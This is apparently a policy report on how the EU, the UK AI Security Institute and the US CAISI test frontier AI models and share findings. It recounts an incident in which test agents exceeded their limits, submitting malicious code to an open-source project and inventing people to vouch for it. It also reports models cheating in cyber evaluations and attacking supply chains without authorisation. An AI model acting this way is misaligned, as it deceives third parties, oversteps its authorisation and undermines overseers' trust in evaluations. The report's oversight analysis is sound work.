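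Brännvall and colleagues therefore want testers to try their methods first on models with known leaks, and then report the smallest leak they can detect. They also ask whether the sandbox plan could set the attacks, measures and thresholds before testing begins. The plan should do this wherever possible, because a company could then no longer choose a convenient threshold after seeing the results, and a notified body would have better grounds for relying on the exit report.

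### Why a company might stay away

Ahern argues that the EU's sandboxes face problems of capacity, coordination and attractiveness. Capacity is the most straightforward problem. Officials need to understand the technology, product safety and fundamental rights, and must work with several other regulators. In June 2025 Ahern found one country with a working sandbox, five actively preparing one, four with declared plans and 16 with no detailed public plans. These lists cover 26 of the 27 member states and omit Greece. The extra year before the deadline should help, but countries will still need to train staff.

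Authorities may interpret the same law differently, so companies could look for the most lenient sandbox. The Act may encourage this, because participation must have the same legal effects throughout the EU. A company that expects tough questions in its own country could apply in another and use the exit report at home. Detailed common rules from the Commission would reduce the incentive to do this.

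Ahern judges how attractive a sandbox is to a company by what the company gives up and what it gets. It may have to show its algorithms and trade secrets to officials who also deal with its competitors. Those officials may discover that the company is far from ready to comply. At the end it gets an exit report, but no certificate and no legal presumption that its product meets the Act's requirements.

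A company can instead get the presumption by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that the EU has officially recognised. Large companies can also pay for private testing and legal advice, and Ahern reports anecdotal evidence that some expect to manage without a sandbox. The 2026 amendments also let more kinds of high-risk product undergo real-world tests outside sandboxes. If a company asks to run such a test and the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the company can usually go ahead, although some countries' laws require express permission.

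The benefits are considerable, especially for a small company. It gets free advice from the people who will interpret the law, protection from fines, and a report that assessors must treat favourably. Some projects also get access to data they couldn't otherwise use. The standards are late, so the easier route to a presumption of conformity isn't fully available yet, and a company that waits for it may lose time.

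I expect the protection from fines to matter less while the high-risk rules are on hold, since a company can't breach duties that don't yet apply.

 The guidance should matter more, because a company that misunderstands the law may have to redesign its product.

Spain's 44 applications suggest that the drawbacks don't deter everyone. But those companies applied when the high-risk rules still seemed close, and interest may fall now that companies have more time to comply.

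Some writers want successful completion of a sandbox to carry a presumption of conformity, so that companies don't have to prove the same thing twice. But the officials who spent months helping a company would then in effect be certifying their own advice, and buyers might take a short supervised test as proof of safety. Luxembourg plans a compromise in which its sandbox gives an assurance of compliance and notified bodies give formal approval. It would help if notified bodies told companies at the start which sandbox tests they would accept.

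### What developers of the most capable models report

The sandboxes are voluntary, but Article 55 is compulsory for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are broadly the frontier models, and the Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

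The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary. Developers can rely on the Code to show that they comply until a harmonised standard replaces it, but those that don't sign must convince the Commission by other means. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to give such a code general validity across the EU.

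Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. Meta's refusal doesn't exempt it from Article 55 of the AI Act.

Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it releases a model in the EU. The report describes the model, what it can do and how the developer expects people to use it. It also explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, including the safety margin it has left and the circumstances in which its reasoning would no longer hold. The Code singles out four risks: loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

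The developer also has to document its tests and mitigations. For each relevant evaluation, it supplies at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs, so an official can see whether an attack reported as failed was a serious attempt. Under the Code, independent outside evaluators should normally test the model as well, and the report should include their findings where confidentiality allows.

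Developers must update the report when something important changes, and usually at least every six months for their most capable models. The AI Office therefore receives information about failures and fixes that a sandbox company could keep from the Commission. But this information is the developer's own account, and the Code doesn't require developers to get the Office's approval before releasing a model.

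### What reaches the public and other companies

The AI Office must treat model reports as confidential under Article 78. The Code asks developers to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary should describe the risk assessment results and the mitigations in general terms. The developer may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that meets the Code's criteria for being at least as safe as one already assessed.

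The developer is thus the first to decide whether the public needs to know. Withholding some details is reasonable, since a precise description of how testers got past a safeguard could help an attacker do the same. But the word "necessary" is a weak basis for openness, because a developer can argue that the AI Office already has the full report and that publishing a summary would not reduce risk.

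Companies further down the supply chain can get some of this information separately. If a company turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, the amended Article 25 requires the original supplier to tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and to give it access for testing where relevant. The supplier can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The information goes only to the company concerned, so a supplier may have to tell each affected customer separately about the same fault.

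The Commission promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models with fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk.

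The Commission must monitor how well the Code works and publish its assessment of whether the Code is adequate. It could use that assessment to report, without naming developers, which safeguards failed in testing and which fixes continued to work. No single developer could write such a comparison, because only the AI Office receives all the reports.

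## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the UK government, but it has no regulatory powers and relies on developers for access. A developer that lets the institute find a dangerous weakness therefore takes less legal risk than a bank that shows a fault to the Financial Conduct Authority. The developer can also avoid the risk by declining to take part.

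The government founded the institute (AISI) in 2023 within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release, according to the dated list of posts on its blog. AISI can't test everything, and it said in 2024 that it had focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models of the time. This focus excludes even widely used applications if they are built on older models.

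### Agreements with developers

AISI's review of 2025 lists partnerships with Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. AISI signed a further research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with ElevenLabs on the risks of AI voices in February 2026.

Microsoft followed on 5 May 2026, announcing agreements with both AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes joint work on methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and checking whether safeguards work. The partners will also study how conversational AI treats users in sensitive contexts. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* states more plainly that the work includes tests of Microsoft's frontier models.

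ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Google and xAI also agreed to testing by both governments. The institute's list of posts includes an agreement with Google DeepMind but none with xAI, so xAI may have agreed to testing only by the American centre.

### From access to publication

An evaluation begins when a developer gives AISI access to a model. The developer may also let AISI switch off the model's classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. AISI tests with the filters off to measure what the model is capable of, and with them on to learn how well they hold up.

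The institute's main subjects include cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. It also studies whether models act against their users' intentions. When it finds a weakness in a safeguard, it can tell the developer straight away. OpenAI says that the institute attacked a prototype of its biosecurity safeguards, then attacked again after OpenAI strengthened it, and that the teams met about once a week. This helps a developer much more than a report after the product has launched.

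AISI shares less with the public. It describes its blog as a place where it shares "many of our tools, findings, and organisational updates", which doesn't commit it to sharing all of them. By the end of 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems, but only three of its blog posts had announced evaluations of commercial models named in the title or summary. Those posts covered five models in total. Some of the other results went into pooled research, such as the institute's report on trends, where readers can't always tell which product a finding is about.

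AISI became more open about individual models in 2026. It published separate accounts of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

It is less clear how much say a developer has over the text. A developer may well see a draft, since somebody has to check it for trade secrets and for details that would help an attacker. Whether it can insist on cuts could differ between agreements. The September post at least shows that AISI can publish an unwelcome finding about a named model from one of its main partners.

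### Zero Energy, a network with no planted way in

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, is one of the institute's most detailed accounts of a test. The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that an AI agent tries to break into. This range is much harder than an earlier one called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones.

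AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. The network follows many practices that experts recommend to real companies.

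Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path that its designers planted for models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim is to find out whether a model can discover and exploit a path by itself in a corporate network whose design has been reviewed by experts. Without a planted path, success is more impressive but failure is harder to interpret. If every model had failed, AISI couldn't have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in.

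Two of the three models it tested got in every time:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 | Critical |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 | Critical |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – | High |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

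Twelve successes in 12 runs would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 78 per cent, but even that would be alarming at $168 an attempt. The figure for GPT-6 Astra leaves out runs that didn't finish. That is fair if a technical fault stopped them, but if they ran out of time or money, the model's real success rate is lower than the figure in the table.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice an intruder during 15 hours of activity and shut it out. The head start is the more serious problem because it weakens the claim that the models found the whole route themselves. Rerunning the test without the error would show how much the head start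 helped.

### How the result bears on OpenAI's own rating

OpenAI rates its models' cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches "Critical", the rating above "High", if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks that exploit them. A model also reaches "Critical" if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

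Zero Energy bears mainly on the second. The network was hardened, the models worked without human help, and nobody had planted a route for them. But it was a single simulated network, so the test can't show that a model could break into many real ones. AISI concluded that the results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. That seems fair, particularly as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, failed every attempt. This outside test separated the models in the same way as OpenAI's own ratings, which is some reassurance that the company isn't understating the danger.

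The comparison covers only OpenAI's models, though AISI expects to test other developers' models on the range later. The current results therefore don't show that OpenAI's models are more dangerous than Anthropic's or Google's. The published results also don't cover the models with their safeguards on, which is how the public uses them.

According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI launched the model, with its Critical rating, about a week later. The institute's results became public on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. A company deciding on launch day whether to adopt the model therefore had OpenAI's assessment but not the government's.

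The result was at least useful to people who will never use the model. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that the pace of progress changes the risk for all organisations, and Constantin reports that the agency told them to reassess their resilience now. A hospital or a water company can act on that advice without knowing how the models got in, so a public account of cyberattacks can leave out the method and still tell potential victims what they need to know. Singapore's case studies include the method but leave out the result.

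### When the institute's own test went wrong

Four months earlier, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) described a failure in one of the institute's own tests, in which AI agents took action against real people and organisations. The institute had been comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

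In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on someone being vigilant.

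Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI used it, or about a fifth. That rate probably overstates how often the model would start behaving this way unprompted, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts left behind by an earlier one.

The test's design also contributed to the agents overstepping their limits. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to complete within its limits, although agents also overstepped in runs where the instructions were sound. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but it didn't explain what internet use was allowed. The agents never broke out of AISI's secure environment and didn't need to,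 because the institute had left the internet open to them.

AISI had some warning. On 21 July, four days before the unsanctioned activity began, it published a finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and didn't reassess it quickly enough. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. General security software triggered the alert three days after the behaviour began.

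Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, on the lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, called the experiment good science and supported disclosing what had happened, but agreed that it should have had live monitoring. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute put more of the responsibility on the people who set the task: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." These views are compatible, because the agents did things that nobody had authorised and the institute had made those things much easier to do.

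### Who learned of the incident, and when

| Date in 2026 | Who learned of it |
|---|---|
| 28 July | AISI's security team, then the NCSC and other authorities |
| 3 August | OpenAI |
| Before publication | GitHub, the site that hosted the open-source project |
| 4 August | The public |

AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Later that day it briefed the NCSC and cut off all users' access to the models under test, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, which draws on the institute's technical report. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had interacted with.

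OpenAI learned of the incident six days after the alert and one day before the public. AISI's incident report gives no date for telling Anthropic, whose model produced most of the behaviour. Six days isn't long to review 122 runs, some of which might have been false alarms. But an early warning, even with few details, could have prompted developers to check the internet settings in their own tests, where they run the same models, sometimes with safeguards off. OpenAI has since said it will review its approach to outside testing, including how testers notify it of incidents.

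AISI published its account a week after detecting the problem. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, notes that the report was preliminary and partially redacted, and that AISI had only a summary of the models' reasoning, generated by the developers' systems. AISI cautioned that such a summary may be less faithful than the original. When Anthropic investigated separate incidents of its own that summer, it could read the full reasoning. AISI couldn't tell from the evidence it had whether the agents understood that they were deceiving real people, which is the most important open question.

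The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work, with tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and changes to how it designs tests. On 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Anthropic left the incident out of its September assessment of its own cases and planned to examine the institute's transcripts separately.

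An outside check is especially important here because AISI was the tester, investigator and publisher. AISI plans an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and was still deciding the review's scope in August.

### What governments share through the international network

AISI also works with its counterparts abroad through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's third joint exercise, published in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK institute led the half on cybersecurity.

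In Singapore's half, the participants tested two models as agents in nine languages. They also tested how well language models could judge an agent's behaviour. The main purpose was to learn how to run such tests, and the models' scores were secondary.

A single institute could easily miss problems that arise when agents are tested in several languages. If an agent refuses to help with a fraud in English but helps in another language, the model may be less safe in that language, the translation may have made the request sound innocent, or the model that graded the answer may have misread it. An institute whose staff speak the language can tell which explanation is right, and the other institutes can then correct their tests.

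These exchanges don't require companies to reveal secrets. Governments can test models that are already available, then share their tasks, scoring instructions and mistakes. AISI also makes much of its testing software public, including Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, and Transect, a tool for following what an agent did during a test.

Governments need a closer arrangement to share a company's confidential results than to share testing methods. Korean officials can learn how to test an agent in Seoul without finding out how an unreleased American model performed in London. The UK and US institutes signed a closer agreement in April 2024 that covers joint testing and shared access to models. AISI's summary of the UK's May 2026 agreement with Australia mentions good practice and research findings, but not access to models.

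In February 2026 the network published points of agreement and open questions on evaluation, and it met again in Seoul that July. If a weakness is found in a model used in every member country, common methods would let the other governments check the finding, but only if someone is allowed to tell them about it. It would help to agree beforehand on what one government may tell the others.

### What voluntary access leaves to the developer

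AISI's position is open to criticism because a developer can limit how long the institute has a model, what it may examine and what it may publish. A developer that dislikes the terms can also refuse to share its next model.

A short test can make a model look safer than it is, because agents often do better when they can work for longer. AISI has shown that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability. AISI spent five months preparing Zero Energy and four days testing GPT-6.2 Astra on it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI imposed that limit, and four days were enough for a model that usually succeeded in less than one. Four days would have left little margin for GPT-6 Astra, whose median time was nearly two days.

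The July incident shows why the scope of AISI's access matters. AISI could turn off the classifiers because the developers trusted it, but it couldn't read the models' full reasoning. Developers have a commercial interest in protecting that reasoning, since competitors could train their own models on it. But an institute needs better evidence than a summary to judge whether a model meant to deceive someone.

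Part of the worry about publication is that an institute that depends on invitations may soften its reports even if nobody asks it to. The record in 2026 is fairly encouraging. AISI published its unflattering finding about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, and OpenAI still gave it a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra six weeks later. One case can't rule out private pressure, and readers can't see the reports that AISI chose not to publish.

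AISI defends cooperation as the better way to learn. When it announced the Microsoft agreement, it called "sustained two-way collaboration" between government and companies essential as AI becomes more capable. The argument has some merit, because a law could require a developer to hand over a model but could not easily make its engineers spend months fixing weaknesses with the testers, as OpenAI's did.

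But a law could set minimum terms for testing without ending that cooperation. It could guarantee the institute enough time, access to a model's full reasoning after a serious incident, and the right to publish its conclusions. The European Commission can already demand information from developers and evaluate their models itself. AISI doesn't need the developer's permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download, and it has published comparisons that name GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

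AISI could also answer part of the criticism without new powers. It already publishes the dates of some tests and whether the safeguards were on. It could add what access it asked for and didn't get, and whether the developer requested changes to the text. Readers could then judge how much to trust a reassuring result, and a developer that had given generous access would lose nothing.

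## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK institute's American counterpart, also tests frontier models before release and depends on developers to supply them. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. But it publishes full reports mainly on Chinese models, and most of what outsiders know about its work on American models comes from the companies that made those models.

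### A small office in a measurement agency

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It isn't a regulator, so it can't require a developer to submit a model or fix it, and it can't delay a release. Cybersecurity Dive described its evaluations as voluntary in May 2026, when the White House was also considering mandatory reviews.

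The government set up the centre as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI, according to NIST. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general.

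The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. It has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly lost the job after four days in spring 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no stated reason. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to also report informally to a White House office.

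A developer that shares an unreleased model with the centre has to trust people who may soon leave. Congress could make the arrangement more stable by establishing the centre in law, which would make it harder for an administration to abolish. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

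### From two agreements to five

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which sets out how the parties intend to work together and usually can't be enforced like a contract. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the memoranda provided for the institute to have access to major new models before and after their release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

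On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Cybersecurity Dive called this a significant reversal for an administration that had scrapped earlier AI security reviews as too burdensome. It traced the change to Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public.

The centre had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the president's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). But the centre didn't explain what had changed, as Desmarais pointed out in *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme*. The new terms might give a company more or less control over publication.

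Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the text of any of the five agreements. The announcement was also hard to find for a time. On 11 May, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had removed it from its website. The link first led to an error message and later to the centre's home page.

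The announcement itself, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is still the best public guide to the terms:

| Subject | What NIST disclosed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Testing can take place before and after release | How early a developer must supply a model |
| Safeguards | Developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed | Whether a developer can refuse |
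| Setting | The agreements support testing in classified environments | Which results become classified |
| Other agencies | Their experts may take part in evaluations and give feedback | What they may do with the results |
| Fixes | The agreements support "voluntary product improvements" | Whether a developer must tell the centre what it changed |
| Publication | Nothing | Who decides, and whether a developer can object |

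In a classified setting, CAISI's testers can compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons or cyberattacks. But the engineers who have to fix a problem may not have security clearance, so they may learn about it only in general terms.

### The TRAINS taskforce

Few people at a standards agency are experts on nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens, so the centre gets that expertise from a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The centre founded the taskforce while it still had its original name. Members come from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health, among others. By May 2026 people from more than ten agencies were taking part.

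CAISI chairs the taskforce. In slides from March, NIST (2026) calls the centre a "central hub" for testing models within the government. It is also the industry's main point of contact for such tests, so a developer can deal with one office instead of ten.

The arrangement also means that more people may learn about a fault. Most of these agencies have no power to punish an AI developer, but their interests may differ from the developer's. The NSA gathers intelligence as well as protecting government systems, so it might see a use for a flaw that CAISI wants the developer to fix. No public document explains how the taskforce would settle such a disagreement.

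The government also buys AI. According to NIST, the centre has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI during procurement. A bad result could therefore cost a developer sales, even though the centre can't fine anyone. It isn't public whether findings from the confidential tests can influence purchasing, which a developer would want to know before handing over a model without its safeguards.

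The March slides list other agreements that give CAISI access to private benchmarks. Its partners include METR, the research organisation RAND and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Test-makers keep some benchmarks private because a model trained on the questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. So part of the centre's secrecy protects the tests, and would be sensible even if no company had asked for it.

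### How a finding gets back into a product

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) give the clearest accounts of what happens after a test. The two companies were the first to sign agreements, and both published their accounts on 12 September that year. Testers found weaknesses in both companies' safeguards and the companies fixed them, although Anthropic was still working on at least one improvement when it published.

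The companies organised the work differently:

| | OpenAI with CAISI | OpenAI with the UK institute | Anthropic with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Security of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for a user | Safeguards against biological misuse | Safeguards on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| Period | July 2025, after early access | From May 2025 until GPT-5's release in August | About a year |
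| Contact | Immediate reports | Meetings about once a week | Daily channels at critical times |
| Response | Fixes within one business day | Changes to software, enforcement and training | Individual repairs and a redesign |
| Retesting | Not mentioned | Repeated rounds | Tests of successive versions |

CAISI's team used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the product was built, then tested the released version. The team at first underestimated the seriousness of what it had found, and revised its assessment after further analysis. If it had been required to file a final report after a few days, it might have stopped at the first assessment, and OpenAI would have had less reason to act quickly.

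The one-day fix is impressive, but OpenAI doesn't mention a second test by CAISI to confirm it worked, though the centre may well have run one. A retest matters because a fix can stop the exact example in a report but leave a similar problem in place. A fix can also create a new fault, as happened when the Singapore medical school updated its voicebot.

The UK institute's work with OpenAI included retests, which the company didn't tie to the launch of any one product. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which OpenAI sorted before deciding how to respond. Some led to changes in the product's software, some to corrections in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to more training for its classifiers. OpenAI also built special versions of its systems for later rounds of testing, based on the institute's findings so far.

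Anthropic's work with the two institutes began as consultation and grew into continuous testing. The company gave them several early versions of its safeguards, then newer ones as it developed them. The institutes could test a model without safeguards and then with progressively more of them, and could read internal documents about the safeguards' design and known problems. After one report, Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of fixing only the single fault. The institutes also advised the company on how much evidence it needed for its claims about risk and how to monitor a model after public release.

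Both companies had an interest in describing the work favourably, and readers can't check their accounts against a government one. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a notice of about three paragraphs, refers readers to the companies' posts for the improvements, and the UK's AI Security Institute did the same. OpenAI also reports that the UK institute thought OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger. The institutes are unlikely to have recommended accounts they thought were false, so the events probably happened much as described.

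It is hard to judge how typical the findings and fixes the companies describe are, because neither company gives the total number of findings or the number it decided not to act on. Anthropic doesn't separate the American centre's findings from the British institute's, or report how long its fixes took. OpenAI reports fixing problems within one business day, but that figure covers a single set of reports about one product and can't be treated as its normal speed.

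Each company chooses what to share, but other developers did get some useful information. Both posts describe some of the problems in general terms, so a competitor could check its own safeguards for them, and Anthropic explains which kinds of access helped testers most. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, also promised to share best practices when the company signed its agreement in 2026.

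### Forty evaluations and a handful of reports

The centre's more than 40 evaluations include tests of advanced models that were still unreleased in May 2026, which it didn't name. OpenAI's Chris Lehane did confirm that the company had supplied GPT-5.5 before its release, so the public can sometimes learn that a test took place without learning the result.

The centre used to publish results for American models too. It tested OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, with the UK institute. The two bodies published their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* with a summary of the findings in each area and a longer technical report.

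Since the centre became CAISI, its reports on individual models have mainly covered Chinese ones. It published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models in September 2025. It tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that November and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed in 2026.

Comparing these reports with the figure of 40 probably makes the centre look more open than it is. NIST gave the figure while describing evaluations under its agreements with developers, and the centre doesn't need an agreement to test a model that anyone can download. If the 40 don't include the Chinese models, the centre has published results from an even smaller share of its confidential tests.

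The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro shows what readers miss when a result stays private. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It first repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests to check that a faulty setup wouldn't cause low scores elsewhere. It also reported how much text the model could process during each longer task, and estimated that the best American models were about eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Another laboratory could repeat much of this work and challenge the estimate.

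For American models, readers mostly depend on system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's 2025 account refers readers to the cards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic lists CAISI among its outside evaluators on a page about its voluntary commitments. A card can be detailed, but the developer writes it and can summarise an outside tester's work in a sentence. Customers can't tell whether CAISI was satisfied with a model just from knowing that CAISI tested it.

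The difference has ordinary explanations. Most of the Chinese models are open-weight, so the centre can test them without promising to keep anything secret. The centre also has a political task. The May announcement lists a clear view of international AI competition among the benefits of the centre's work, and NIST has assigned it to help ensure American dominance of international standards.

A hospital choosing between DeepSeek and an American model can read a government report on the Chinese model's security problems but may find nothing comparable on the American one. It could easily conclude that the American model has fewer problems, when the government just hasn't published them. The centre's reports, including the 21-page one on GLM-5.2, do use American models for comparison, but mainly to assess the Chinese model.

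### A reported order to stop publishing

In June 2026, news outlets reported that the Trump administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. Hsiao (2026) summarises the coverage in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. The news came a week after Executive Order 14409 called for a classified process to assess models' cyber capabilities.

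Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. In a letter from his office (2026), he argued that open findings help later researchers and that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The White House didn't answer the news agency's specific questions.

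The halt wasn't complete. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model released on 16 July, more than a month after the reported order. It found Kimi K3 well behind the newest frontier models in preliminary cyber tests. The centre has also kept publishing guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, invites comments on a draft about measuring how much AI improves what people can do.

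Perhaps the order exempted Chinese models, or the government relaxed it, or officials made an exception for joint work with the British. In any case, the centre still tells the public how to test models but publishes little about the results of its tests of American ones.

### Does access depend on silence?

The best argument for confidentiality is that it makes companies more willing to give the kind of access that OpenAI and Anthropic gave testers, which included unprotected models, unfinished safeguards and internal documents. A company would be foolish to share these if a competitor could read about them the next month, or if an attacker could learn about a fault before the company had fixed it. Without confidentiality, the centre might be limited to testing finished products, which are more expensive to redesign.

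This argument is a reason to delay publication and edit carefully, but not to keep results private after a fix. OpenAI allowed publication of the o1 results and kept working with the centre. The UK institute has published unwelcome findings about a named OpenAI model and still got access to the next one. The reported order of June 2026 came from the White House and concerned national security, so it isn't evidence that developers demanded secrecy.

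Outsiders can't tell which findings led to changes. If the centre sent a developer 20 reports and the developer acted on 15, the public might read about three successful fixes and never hear about the five reports the developer set aside. The developer may have had good reasons, since some faults are trivial and some fixes make a product worse. But outsiders can't judge those reasons, and a developer that ignored serious warnings could publish much the same account as one that acted on them.

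Jake Taylor, who set up the centre, wants more of the checking done in public. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he calls for standard testing tools and safety benchmarks that outsiders can see and understand. When the 2026 agreements came out, Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, made the more modest request that the centre publish what it is testing for. It could do so in general terms without giving away test questions or company secrets.

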